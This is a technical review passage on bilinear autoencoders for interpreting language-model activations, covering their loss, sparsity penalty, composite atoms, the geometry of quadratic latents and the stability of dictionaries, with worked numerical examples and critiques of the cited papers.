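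Leaving out σ raises the loss only slightly. In a model with about 30 million parameters, the final loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the usual gated layer, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by fading out the nonlinearity over 120 million tokens and training for another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity.

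The method needs meaningful output directions to start from, and in deep models these come from an SAE. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular even when the concepts behind them are not, so a high-rank matrix may not split into readable parts. Pearce and colleagues suggest learning a dictionary rather than using eigenvectors. The method also applies only to bilinear layers, which most existing models lack. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) addresses this limitation with a new architecture, the χ-net, which people can analyse from its weights at every depth. A bilinear autoencoder leaves the network unchanged and puts the quadratic part in a separate model.

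### Reconstructing products instead of activations

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, train this separate model on the activations of an ordinary network. Each latent multiplies two weighted sums:

z_i = (l_i · x)(r_i · x) = x^T W_i x, with W_i = l_i r_i^T

There is no ReLU and no rule that keeps only the largest latents, so a latent can be negative and is rarely exactly zero.

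The decoder rebuilds xx^T instead of x. Dooms and Gauderis call the space of all pairwise products the lifted space. The reconstruction is

X̂ = z_1 W_1 + z_2 W_2 + ...

with the same matrices W_i that the encoder uses. This makes the decoder tied, and giving it separate weights hardly changed the results. Since z_i is a weighted sum of the entries of xx^T, both encoder and decoder are linear in the lifted space, and one can add or compare latents by adding or comparing their matrices. A decoder could not produce x itself from this code, which is the same for x and −x.

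For activations x with 1,024 entries, xx^T has 524,800 distinct entries, so 16,384 latents can span about 3% of the lifted space's dimensions. An ordinary SAE with as many latents has 16 for every dimension of x and could learn to copy its input if it had no sparsity constraint. The bilinear autoencoder has too few latents to copy xx^T, so training has to select which products to keep even without a sparsity penalty.

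### A loss that never forms the matrix

Computing the error directly would mean building a matrix of about a million entries for every token. Dooms and Gauderis avoid this by expanding the square. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices. Then

‖X̂ − xx^T‖² = ⟨X̂, X̂⟩ − 2⟨X̂, xx^T⟩ + ⟨xx^T, xx^T⟩

The last term equals ‖x‖⁴, the fourth power of the activation's length. In the middle term, X̂ is the sum of the z_i W_i, and ⟨W_i, xx^T⟩ is just z_i, so the term reduces to the sum of the squared latents. (This step relies on the tied decoder.) The first term contains every pair of latents, multiplied by the inner product of their atoms. If K is the table of these inner products, K_ij = ⟨W_i, W_j⟩, the loss is

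z^T K z − 2 z^T z + ‖x‖⁴

For rank-1 atoms, K_ij = (l_i · l_j)(r_i · r_j), which can be computed from the vectors alone. Machine learning has long used a similar shortcut, the kernel trick, to work in spaces too large to represent explicitly, but here training also learns K.

For x = (2, 1) again, xx^T has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and ‖x‖⁴ = 25. Suppose the autoencoder has two latents, the squares of the two coordinates. One atom has a single 1 in the upper left corner and the other has a single 1 in the lower right. They do not overlap, so K is the identity matrix. The code is (4, 1) and the loss is 17 − 34 + 25 = 8. Computing the error directly from the reconstruction gives the same result, because X̂ has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) and misses two entries of 2, each of which adds 4 to the error.

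| Atoms | Code z | z^T K z | −2 z^T z | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squared coordinates | (4, 1) | 17 | −34 | 8 |
| The same, plus the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), divided by √2 | (4, 1, 2√2) | 25 | −50 | 0 |
| Two squared coordinates, plus the squared projection onto (1, 1)/√2 | (4, 1, 4.5) | 59.75 | −74.5 | 10.25 |

The atom in the second row supplies exactly the missing entries. The atom added in the third row also contains them, but it overlaps with the first two, so the decoder counts the squared coordinates twice and the error rises. The overlap appears in K as off-diagonal entries of 1/2. The loss therefore discourages redundant atoms without a separate penalty.

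An error of 8 is larger relative to a short activation than to a long one. Dooms and Gauderis therefore scale every activation to length one before training, and the 2026 follow-up by Dooms and colleagues divides the error by ‖x‖⁴ instead. Both methods give the first row of the table a relative error of 8/25, or 32%.

### Atomic, composite and unrestricted atoms

The useful atom in the second row has rank 2, so it is not a single squared projection. The main design choice is how complicated an atom may be, and the 2026 paper describes three options as hypotheses about xx^T. Each assumes that xx^T is a sparse weighted sum of symmetric matrices, by analogy with the linear representation hypothesis for x. Dooms and colleagues treat these hypotheses as working assumptions for building a dictionary and leave it to experiments to test whether real activations fit them.

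Under the atomic hypothesis, every atom is the outer product of one vector with itself, w_i w_i^T, and the latent is a squared projection (times a constant if w_i does not have length one). Under the composite hypothesis, an atom is a mixture of a few rank-1 matrices from a shared set:

W_i = C_i1 w_1 w_1^T + C_i2 w_2 w_2^T + ...

Most of the mixing weights C_ij are zero, and the nonzero ones are the same for every input. The rank-2 atom above is such a mixture, with weight 1/√2 on the direction (1, 1)/√2 and −1/√2 on (1, −1)/√2. The quadratic hypothesis removes the limit on C, so an atom can have any rank.

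For composites, training keeps only the largest 0.1% of the entries in C. With 8,192 latents and 16,384 base atoms, that is about 134,000 of about 134 million entries, or 16 per latent on average. Since the limit applies to C as a whole, some latents can use many base atoms and others only one or two. Dooms and colleagues tighten the limit gradually over the first half of training and fix the set of nonzero entries for the last fifth, which makes training more stable.

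The code departs slightly from the definitions. It keeps two vectors l and r for each base atom, even in the atomic version, so an "atomic" latent can be a product of two different weighted sums. The symmetric part of its matrix then has rank up to 2, as noted in a footnote to the 2026 paper. For x = (2, 1), a latent with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) equals 2, as does a second latent with l and r swapped, and together they fill in the missing off-diagonal entries. The atomic version in the experiments is therefore somewhat more flexible than squared projections.

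Across the even layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, unrestricted atoms gave the lowest error, composites came second and atomic ones last. Dooms and colleagues conclude that composites recover structure that atomic latents miss, and that concepts occupy more directions than composites allow. But an unrestricted model can reproduce any composite model of the same size, so if training works, its error should be at least as low on almost any data. The ordering alone is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises concepts.

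The 2025 paper mixes latents differently, computing 16,384 rank-1 latents and compressing them into 2,048 combinations with a dense matrix D before decoding. Latents that D combines strongly are likely to belong together, so Dooms and Gauderis look for groups in D^T D after training and merge the top ten members of a group into one latent. This bottleneck lowered the error in all but the first few layers, even though the decoder receives fewer numbers. That result is more informative than the ordering in the 2026 paper, because the extra matrix narrows the code as well as adding flexibility. With a sparse C, grouping happens during training, without a later clustering step.

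### Sparsity that ignores scale

Nothing so far makes a latent specific. To avoid the shrinkage that an SAE's usual penalty causes, both papers penalise Hoyer density, a measure that Hoyer introduced in 2004. For one latent, collect its values on the n inputs of a batch into a vector z and compute

(‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ the square root of the sum of squares. If a latent has the values (8, 0, 0, 0) on four inputs, both norms are 8 and the density is 0. For (2, 2, 2, 2) they are 8 and 4, and the density is 1. For (3, 1, 0, 0) it is about 0.26. Multiplying all the values by ten multiplies both norms by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, so shrinking a latent gains nothing. The penalty falls only if the values become more concentrated on a few inputs.

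A latent with equal values on k inputs and zeros elsewhere has density (√k − 1)/(√n − 1). Dooms and Gauderis state k/n as the upper limit, which is too low. In the 2025 setup, a batch has 16,384 inputs, so such a latent has a density of 0.2 if it is active on about 4% of them and 0.6 if it is active on about 36%. Random values from a normal distribution have a density of about 0.8.

The total loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight α times the average density. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 cut the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the error, but larger values raised the error. Even with α = 1, about 2% of latents stayed active on a large share of inputs.

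The 2026 version subtracts a learned constant b_i from each latent before measuring its density. For example, a latent with values (5, 5, 5, 9) on four inputs has a density of 0.92, even though its value is clearly higher on the last input. With b = 5, the values become (0, 0, 0, 4) and the density is 0. Subtracting a constant suits squared projections, which can't be negative and so can't average to zero. But the constant is used only in the penalty. In the reconstruction, the latent still contributes 5 times its atom on the first three inputs, so a latent can count as sparse even if it is large on almost every input.

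Dooms and colleagues also argue that quadratic latents are inherently sparse. They prove that, for random activations of length one, a squared projection exceeds a threshold τ less often than a plain projection, and that the ratio shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. With τ = 1/2 and 1,024 dimensions, the ratio is about 10^−56. But the comparison applies the same threshold to two different scales. A squared projection exceeds 1/2 when the plain projection is above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. If the plain latent's threshold is raised to match, the squared latent is active exactly twice as often, because it also responds to negative projections. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect sparser codes.

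Dooms and Gauderis recorded 128,000 values of a trained latent for possessive pronouns such as "their" and "its", and 99% were smaller than 2 × 10^−5 in magnitude. Two random directions of length one would typically give products of around 10^−3, so this latent is close to zero on most text. The paper is inconsistent about whether this autoencoder used the penalty, so how much the penalty contributed is unclear. Bilinear autoencoders still produce much denser codes than SAEs. When Dooms and Gauderis added a TopK step after the multiplication, they had to keep more than 500 latents per input to match the error of their other versions.

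### Putting latents in order of importance

The 2025 paper also proposes a loss that orders the latents. It extends the Matryoshka objective from a few nested portions of the dictionary to all of them, summing the errors from using the first latent alone, the first two, and so on up to the full dictionary.

The three latents that perfectly reconstruct (2, 1) illustrate this effect. Their atoms don't overlap, so each latent lowers the error by its squared value, which is 16 for the first squared coordinate, 8 for the product and 1 for the second squared coordinate. Adding them in that order leaves errors of 9, 1 and 0, which sum to 10. Moving the last latent to the front gives errors of 24, 8 and 0, which sum to 32. The plain loss is 0 for both orders, but the cumulative loss is lower when the latents that reduce the error most come first.

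The computation hardly changes. Latents i and j appear together in every portion that includes the later one, so it is enough to multiply K_ij by the number of such portions and weight the other terms similarly. The first of 16,384 latents now counts 16,384 times and the last only once, so the density penalty needs matching weights to keep its influence.

With a limited number of latents, the ordered autoencoder reconstructs better than an unordered one whose latents Dooms and Gauderis sorted afterwards by repeatedly adding the one that most improved reconstruction. When all latents are used, the ordered autoencoder has the higher error. Toward the end of training, its reconstruction got worse while the total loss still fell, possibly because latents were swapping places. Dooms and Gauderis suspect that the first latents get too much weight, but they did not try a gentler schedule. The 2026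 paper drops the ordering.

### Time, memory and training data

For 16,384 latents, K has about 268 million entries, and computing z^T K z takes about as many multiplications per token. The encoder and decoder of an ordinary SAE of the same size together take about 34 million. Using the symmetry of K halves the work, but doubling the number of latents still quadruples it. Memory is less of a problem because one can compute K in blocks and discard each block after use, which makes memory grow only linearly with the number of latents. K is also unnecessary after training, when the encoder only computes the weighted sums and multiplies them.

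| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base |
| Layers | Mainly 18, with errors across layers | Even layers, with a closer look at 18 |
| Entries per activation | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Latents | 16,384 of rank 1, optionally compressed to 2,048 | 8,192, from 16,384 base atoms |
| Mixing | Dense matrix D | Sparse matrix C with 0.1% of entries |
| Density penalty | No offset, α = 0.1 | Learned offset, α = 0.3 |
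| Tokens per step × steps | 16,384 × 1,024 | 8,192 × 2,048 |
| Time on an RTX 4080 graphics card | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Other models | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B |

The number of training tokens is uncertain. Both papers list about 8 million, but their batch sizes and step counts multiply to 16.8 million, and the 2025 appendix mentions 16 million elsewhere. Either figure is far below the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used for their SAEs. The 2026 paper's training text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Both papers use the Muon optimiser, which Dooms and Gauderis found to be 2 to 10 times faster than Adam, the common choice.

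There have been few larger runs. Dooms and Gauderis trained one autoencoder with the bottleneck and 32 latents per dimension on 256 million tokens, and its relative error fell steadily to 0.14. Dooms and colleagues trained a composite autoencoder on about 64 million tokens for the online viewer of their latents. Errors were about 20% higher on the older GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M than on Qwen3. They were much higher on Llama-3.2-1B, which Dooms and colleagues attribute to the size of its activations, which have 2,048 entries. Doubling the number of entries quadruples the number of products, but the number of latents stayed the same. Keeping the same ratio of latents to products would therefore require four times as many latents each time the width doubles, and 16 times as much computation for z^T K z.

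### Losing the sign

A bilinear autoencoder gives x and −x the same code. According to Dooms and colleagues, this can be an advantage when a network uses a direction and its opposite for one concept, because an SAE would need two latents there. It can be a disadvantage when the two directions have different meanings, as in the negation example from Pearce and colleagues. One latent turned sentiment positive and another turned it negative, and their atoms pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. A squared projection onto that line can't tell the two apart.

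The latents lose only the activation's overall sign. If one coordinate changes sign, from (2, 1) to (2, −1), the product latent changes from 2√2 to −2√2. A composite latent can therefore indicate whether two projections have the same sign. If every activation had a nonzero projection onto some fixed direction, always with the same sign, the products with that projection would determine the signs of all the other projections.

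Recovering an activation from X̂ takes an extra step. A perfect reconstruction has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖x‖², and its unit eigenvector times ‖x‖ is either x or −x, so one more bit is needed to pick the sign. For (2, 1), the eigenvalue is 5. An imperfect X̂ usually has several nonzero eigenvalues, and the natural choice is to use the largest. If the code for (2, 1) contains only the two squared coordinates, X̂ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and this procedure returns (2, 0) or (−2, 0). The second coordinate is lost even though the code contains its square. Both papers measure error in the lifted space and leave experiments that change the network's activations to future work.

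Another way to keep the sign of x is to append a 1 to it, as Pearce and colleagues do to handle the constants in a bilinear layer. For example, (2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1). The last column of this vector's outer product with itself is (2, 1, 1), so the lifted space contains the original activation as well as its products. Dooms and Gauderis mention bias terms only as a possible extension.

### Dead latents and full-rank latents

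A dead latent stays at or near zero on every input, wasting a place in the dictionary. In a ReLU-based SAE, a latent is dead when the weighted sum inside the ReLU is negative on all inputs. It then has no effect on the reconstruction and gets no gradient that could change it. A bilinear latent is a product of two weighted sums, so it has no comparable range of inputs where it is constantly zero. It dies only if both weight vectors, l and r, shrink toward zero together, which a penalty on the size of the latents encourages.

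*Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short online summary by Dooms and Gauderis of their paper, states that the scale-invariant penalty avoids dead latents altogether. It bases this claim on the form of the penalty and gives no count of dead latents. The penalty does remove the pull toward zero, but it doesn't rule out tiny latents, since a latent that is 0.001 on one input and 0 on the rest has a density of 0, the best possible score. Only the reconstruction error pushes such a latent to grow. Dead latents can be found without data, because the diagonal entry K_ii is the squared size of atom i, which is close to zero for a dead latent. The online viewer reports the same quantity, relative to the average latent, as importance.

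Full-rank latents are harder to notice, because they come with the best reconstructions. When Dooms and colleagues put no limit on C, most latents in layer 18 used nearly all of the available directions. Such a latent still has eigenvectors, but no small group of them describes it, and a three-dimensional picture shows only a fraction of what it responds to. One can detect this from the eigenvalues λ of the atom through its effective rank:

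(Σ|λ|)² / Σλ²

Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, the values 3 and 1 give 1.6, and 1,024 equal ones give 1,024. With the 0.1% limit, five directions capture most of the typical latent. In an autoencoder, low rank appeared only when the training procedure enforced it, whereas Pearce and colleagues found that trained bilinear layers often have a few dominant eigenvalues without any such rule.

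## Reading concept geometry from quadratic latents

An atom of low effective rank responds to only a few directions in activation space, which are the eigenvectors of its matrix. Plotting activations along these directions shows the shape the points form. The atom determines the axes of the plot, whereas in principal component analysis the axes depend on which activations are collected. The shape still comes from the activations, and it need not match the surfaces on which the latent is constant.

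### From a matrix to a plot

With W taken as symmetric, and with eigenvectors v_1, v_2, ... and eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, ..., a latent z = x^T W x is a weighted sum of squared projections:

z = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + ...

Pearce and colleagues point out two advantages of this form. It has no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes separately. Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues also gives the best approximation to W for a given rank. The remaining steps are to project each activation onto the leading two or three eigenvectors, plot the result as a point, and read the text each point came from.

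"Best" refers to the entries of W, and the directions with the largest eigenvalues may not contribute most to the latent on real activations. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and an activation has projections of 1 and 20 onto the two eigenvectors. The first eigenvector then contributes 1 to the latent and the second contributes 4, even though its eigenvalue is 100 times smaller. Plots of the top eigenvectors should therefore be accompanied by a check of how much of the latent's value they account for on real text.

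The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so flipping an axis of the plot gives an equally valid picture. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors work equally well as axes, so only the plane is meaningful.

Dooms and Gauderis made their 2025 plots by merging ten strongly interacting latents into one matrix, taking its three leading eigenvectors, and projecting the 64,000 most active of 256,000 inputs onto them. The online viewer from 2026 covers all 8,192 latents of a composite autoencoder and draws its points from about 8 million tokens. A token's chance of selection grows roughly with the fourth power of the latent's value, so a token with twice the value is about 16 times as likely to appear. The viewer also shows how much of the sum of absolute eigenvalues the plotted directions account for. If the eigenvalues are 3, −2,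 1, 1 and 1, for example, the first three axes account for (3 + 2 + 1)/8, or 75%.

Selecting only the most active inputs keeps the many weak activations from hiding everything else, but it can also create a shape. For example, if a latent equals the squared distance from the origin in a round cloud of normally distributed points in a plane, the most active quarter of the points forms a ring with a hole 1.67 standard deviations in radius. Dooms and Gauderis argue that any visible structure must be present in the original activations because the projection is linear. This is true of the projection, but the argument doesn't account for the selection of inputs, and their appendix warns of an illusory gap where the weakly active inputs are missing. A ring centred on the origin is therefore weak evidence of a ring in the activations unless the hole remains in a plot of all the inputs.

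### Where a latent is large

Suppose a latent counts as active when its value exceeds a threshold τ. If the latent has one eigenvector, with a positive eigenvalue λ, it is inactive wherever the projection onto that eigenvector lies between −√(τ/λ) and √(τ/λ). This inactive region is a slab, the space between two parallel flat boundaries, and the latent is active on both sides of it.

With several positive eigenvalues, the inactive region is an ellipsoid. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the threshold is 4, the region's boundary is 4p² + q² = 4, where p and q are the two projections. It extends 1 unit from the origin along the first eigenvector and 2 along the second, so a larger eigenvalue brings the boundary closer. The region is an ellipse only within the plane of the two eigenvectors, and in a 1,024-dimensional space it continues without limit along the other 1,022 directions. If all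 the eigenvalues are negative, the same regions apply with the sign of the latent reversed.

When some eigenvalues are positive and others are negative, the boundary is a hyperboloid. The latent is large and positive far out along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, large and negative far out along those with negative eigenvalues, and zero on a cone between them.

These regions are easier to picture once the activations have length one and so lie on a sphere.

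| Eigenvalues | Boundary of the inactive region | Where the latent is large on the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| One, positive | Slab | Two opposite caps, around v_1 and −v_1 |
| Several, positive and similar in size | Ellipsoid | A band around the part of the sphere that the eigenvectors span |
| Positive and negative | Hyperboloid | Positive caps around one pair of opposite directions, negative caps around another |

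The two caps in the first row can produce an exclusive or. If u and v are the perpendicular directions of two features a and b, and the eigenvector is (u − v)/√2, then the squared projection is (a − b)²/2, which is 1/2 when exactly one feature is present and 0 when both or neither are. Pearce and colleagues found this useful in a classifier of clothing images, where the leading eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Such an eigenvector has positive and negative regions, and an image that covers only one of them gives a large value.

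### A circle takes three quadratic latents

Let w1 and w2 be perpendicular directions of length one, and let an activation in their plane lie at distance r from the origin and angle θ, so that its projections are p = r cos θ and q = r sin θ. The atom w1w1^T + w2w2^T gives

p² + q² = r²

at every angle. The latent therefore detects that an activation extends into this plane and how far, but its value is the same for every point on a circle around the origin. To find the angle, one has to go back to the activation and compute p and q separately. With a minus sign, w1w1^T − w2w2^T gives

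p² − q² = r² cos 2θ

which does depend on the angle but takes every value more than once. A third atom, w1w2^T + w2w1^T, gives 2pq = r² sin 2θ. For seven weekdays at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, the three latents have these values:

| Day | p² + q² | p² − q² | 2pq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Wednesday | 1 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
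| Thursday | 1 | 0.62 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Saturday | 1 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Sunday | 1 | −0.22 | −0.97 |

The second latent alone does not distinguish Thursday from Friday, but the second and third together distinguish all seven days. They would not distinguish all twelve months, because January and July lie opposite each other on the circle. Their activations within the plane are therefore x and −x, and every quadratic latent restricted to the plane has the same value for both.

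Dooms and colleagues write that a composite latent of rank r can achieve "compact capture" of any manifold in the r-dimensional space of its eigenvectors. A circle then needs one rank-2 composite and a sphere one rank-3 composite, where an SAE needs r atoms. This use of the term is looser than that of Bhalla and colleagues, who count a manifold as captured only if the atoms reconstruct every point on it. For any point x on the circle, the first of the three atoms, scaled to length one, reconstructs only half of the squared length of xx^T, while all three together reconstruct it completely. A bilinear autoencoder thus needs three latents to describe the circle fully, one more than an additive decoder whose latents can be negative. The single composite does identify the circle's plane, which an SAE that tiles the circle with patches would leave for a later clustering step to find.

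Neuroscience has a close parallel in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006), which develops tools for analysing quadratic functions as models of how cells in the cortex respond to images. One tool searches for the image of fixed size that gives the strongest response, and another searches for changes to that image that hardly affect the response. A web page on the same project, *Analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, lists five such changes for one unit, which correspond to phase, rotation, shift, curvature and size. Phase is the position of the light and dark bands in a striped pattern. Two striped patterns a quarter of a period apart span a plane, and shifting the stripes moves the image around a circle in that plane, as moving from Monday to Tuesday does in the weekday plane. The image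 that gives the strongest response would not, on its own, show that the response hardly changes around this circle.

### Off-centre rings and paraboloids

The function x^T W x has the same value at x and −x, so every surface on which it is constant is symmetric about the origin. A circle centred elsewhere lacks this symmetry, as does a paraboloid (a parabola rotated about its axis). Yet two of the four plots that Dooms and Gauderis chose to include show an off-centre triangle for meanings of "new" and an off-centre circle for the first digits of years, and they also mention oriented cones and paraboloids in a diagram.

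A plot can be off-centre because its points show where activations lie, and these need not follow a surface on which the latent is constant. For example, if the years lie on a circle of radius 1 around the point (3, 0), the latent p² + q² ranges from 4 at the point nearest the origin to 16 at the farthest. The atom then identifies the plane that contains the circle, but not the circle itself.

The atom can describe the circle if the activations have a third coordinate t that is always 1. The quadratic form

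(p − 3t)² + q²

has no linear term, but for t = 1 it equals (p − 3)² + q², which is 1 everywhere on the off-centre circle. Likewise, the surface tw = p² + q² is a cone in four dimensions, and its slice at t = 1 is the paraboloid w = p² + q². The 1 that Pearce and colleagues append to the activation is such a coordinate. Berkes and Wiskott include linear and constant terms in the form itself. The bilinear autoencoders do neither, so they can describe off-centre surfaces only if the network's activations already have a nearly constant projection onto some direction. Dooms and Gauderis don't test whether Qwen's activations have such a direction.

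The two eigenvectors of (p − 3t)² + q² are proportional to (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, 0), and the projections of the circle's points onto them are centred on zero. An atom that fits an off-centre circle this way would therefore produce a centred plot. The plot for years is off-centre, which suggests that the atom captures only a space containing the circle, although a matrix of higher rank could combine the two effects. Checking whether the latent's value stays constant around the ring would show whether the atom fits the circle itself.

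### How selective a squared projection is

The reading of latents as detectors of particular regions would be stronger if quadratic latents ignored unrelated inputs better than linear ones. The theorem that Dooms and colleagues offer in support of this loses its force, as noted earlier, once a projection and its square have matching thresholds. For a random activation x of length one in d dimensions and a direction w, it compares how often (w · x)² and w · x exceed the same τ, and gives a ratio that shrinks like

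exp(−dτ(1 − τ)/2)

This rate is also wrong for a fixed τ. The proof replaces w · x with a normally distributed variable, which is accurate for projections of typical size, around 1/√d, but not for ones as large as 1/2. The exact calculation uses areas on the sphere. The activations with w · x > τ form a cap, and in high dimensions its share of the sphere is proportional to

(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / τ

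The square exceeds τ on two opposite caps with threshold √τ, whose share is proportional to 2(1 − τ)^((d−1)/2)/√τ. Since 1 − τ² = (1 − τ)(1 + τ), dividing the second by the first leaves a ratio of about

2√τ (1 + τ)^(−(d−1)/2)

For d = 1,024, the two formulas compare as follows:

| τ | Ratio from the stated rate | Ratio from the areas of caps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^−20 | 10^−21 |
| 0.5 | 10^−56 | 10^−90 |
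| 0.9 | 10^−20 | 10^−142 |

The two nearly agree for small τ and then diverge. The stated rate implies that the difference between the two kinds of latent shrinks again as τ approaches 1, but it keeps growing. The theorem's conclusion that the ratio is exponentially small at equal τ is therefore correct, but understated.

In low dimensions, the square of a projection isn't more selective than the projection itself, even when both have the same threshold. In three dimensions, the projection of a random point on the sphere is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. It exceeds 1/4 with probability 3/8, while its square exceeds 1/4 with probability 1/2.

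A fairer comparison uses a measure that ignores scale, such as the Hoyer density from the training penalty. For random activations in many dimensions, the density is about 0.80 for a plain projection, 0.58 for a squared projection, and 0.64 for the product of projections onto two perpendicular directions. Squaring makes values more uneven because it enlarges the large ones relative to the small ones, but the effect is modest and hardly depends on the dimension. Without the penalty, the 2025 autoencoder's density was about what random directions would give on random activations, so the selectivity of the trained latents seems to come mainly from the penalty.

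### Shapes in Qwen3.5-0.8B

Dooms and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of every latent in layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B and measured how much of each latent the first one, three and five account for. They found that five directions usually suffice for composite latents, whereas unrestricted latents are nearly full-rank. Many composite latents are close to one-dimensional, with a long tail that use more directions.

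Dooms and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional shapes are common in language models and that linear methods often miss them. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the two autoencoders were given the same activations. The difference in rank therefore comes from the limit on the mixing matrix, and the typical number of directions would probably change with that limit. The limit did allow more than five directions, since the average latent can use 16 base atoms with up to two directions each. Low rank in the composite autoencoder is therefore partly a result of optimisation, but we still can't infer a concept's dimension from it.

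A useful control would be to train the same autoencoder on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations and compare the ranks. If a similar tail of higher-rank latents appeared, the tail would not be evidence about concepts. Dooms and Gauderis made a related comparison for reconstruction error. They estimated the lowest error possible on random inputs, and their autoencoders had lower error on real activations at every size they tried, up to 64 latents per dimension. So the products in real activations have structure, but this comparison doesn't test whether that structure consists of shapes like those in the plots.

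The viewer makes it possible to look at latents one at a time, and Dooms and colleagues describe four recurring patterns.

| Pattern | Arrangement of the points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | Along a line or narrow cone | Latent 6885, active on particular years |
| Cluster | Separate groups in a shared space, with no linear order | Latent 1972, active on references to the USA, with a small cluster for each token of "U.S." |
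| Interpolation | A concept lies smoothly between others | Latent 384, on "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici, between "of" in names such as Joan of Arc and unrelated uses of "de" |
| Subset | Related inputs in two regions, with opposite signs of the latent | Latent 3021, which separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place |

An ordinary SAE already handles the cone with one atom. For clusters, an SAE could use one atom per group, but it would lose the connection between the groups, just as it loses the order of the weekdays when it tiles their circle with separate atoms. The subset pattern needs both positive and negative eigenvalues, which let the sign of a single latent separate two uses of a word. An ordinary SAE, whose ReLU latents can't be negative, would have to split the two uses between two latents or merge them into one.

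Interpolation is the hardest of the four to establish from a plot, because compressing points from 1,024 dimensions into three will often place one group between two others by accident. Engels and colleagues had a better test for weekdays, since they could write phrases such as "very late on Monday" and check that the activation moved toward Tuesday. A similar test for latent 384 would use phrases that become gradually more name-like and check whether the activation also shifts gradually.

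### Chosen examples and arbitrary ones

Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates in roughly an hour and published four. Most concepts looked linear, with a large cloud near zero and one or a few directions sticking out, but about half showed some additional nonlinear structure. Their search had already selected these candidates for strong interaction between latents, so that share probably overstates how common such structure is across the dictionary.

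For comparison, Dooms and Gauderis also show the first four latents without selection. One is active on conditional clauses, especially on "if", and forms a single direction. Another responds to the phrase "at the" along an off-centre line. A third responds most strongly to a comma followed by "and", with texts containing only one of the two on either side of this region. The fourth has words like "world" and "international" at one end and words like "believe" and "feel" at the other. They suspect that these two concepts merely share a space. Such an accidental combination can look exactly like the subset pattern on a plot. Only the meaning of the words suggests that "in" before a time and "in" before a place are related, while "global" and "think" are not.

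The 2026 paper follows a similar procedure with the first latents by index in the viewer, leaving out two that are active on most inputs, as about 10% of all latents are. Dooms and colleagues class two of the remaining six as primarily linear and the others as closer to clusters. None is a smooth curve like the more striking examples. Their slides from May 2026 also show selected examples, in which words that express intensity form a triangle, years form a curve, and holy people and places form another curve. These examples show that the method can find curved shapes, but the latents taken by index are a better guide to what a user will see in the viewer.

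The viewer's word labels need similar care. The language model Claude labeled each of the 20 most important latents with two to four words in a single pass over the most active contexts, and nobody has evaluated these labels.

### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

If an atom describes a real feature of the network, a second training run should find it again. Bilinear autoencoders allow an exact comparison without any text, because the atoms determine the whole reconstruction. Dooms and Gauderis compare the two linear maps from xx^T to X̂. For dictionaries with atoms W_i and W′_j, their similarity is

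2 Σ⟨W_i, W′_j⟩² / (Σ⟨W_i, W_j⟩² + Σ⟨W′_i, W′_j⟩²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of atoms. It equals 1 only if both autoencoders reconstruct every input identically, and renumbering the latents doesn't change it. (The 2026 paper writes the formula with the tables K and K′ of inner products within each dictionary. Taken literally, this version would depend on the numbering, so it is probably a slip in the notation.)

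A second measure compares individual latents. It matches the two dictionaries' latents one to one to maximize total similarity, then calculates how much of the overall agreement the matched latents account for.

Agreement between autoencoders is much lower for individual latents than overall. In the 2026 experiments, autoencoders that differed only in the sparsity penalty had 15–50% agreement between individual latents. Their overall agreement, which compares the spaces their atoms span, was more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Individual agreement was even lower between atomic, composite and unrestricted autoencoders, but overall agreement remained high. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis found 98% overall similarity at comparable sparsity and over 99% between random seeds, but markedly less between the densest and the sparsest autoencoders. Their individual score was 0.5 to 0.6. This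 is closer to perfect agreement than it appears, because an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8. Its own latents overlap, so even the correct pairing misses part of the agreement.

The weekday plane shows how both results can hold. One dictionary could contain p² + q², p² − q² and 2pq, each scaled to an atom of length one, and another could contain p², q² and √2 pq. Both reconstruct every activation in the plane perfectly, so their overall similarity is 1, but only the last latent of each has an exact counterpart in the other. Someone inspecting the first dictionary would report a latent for the circle, while someone inspecting the second would report two separate directions. Both have the same reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty and the limit on mixing.

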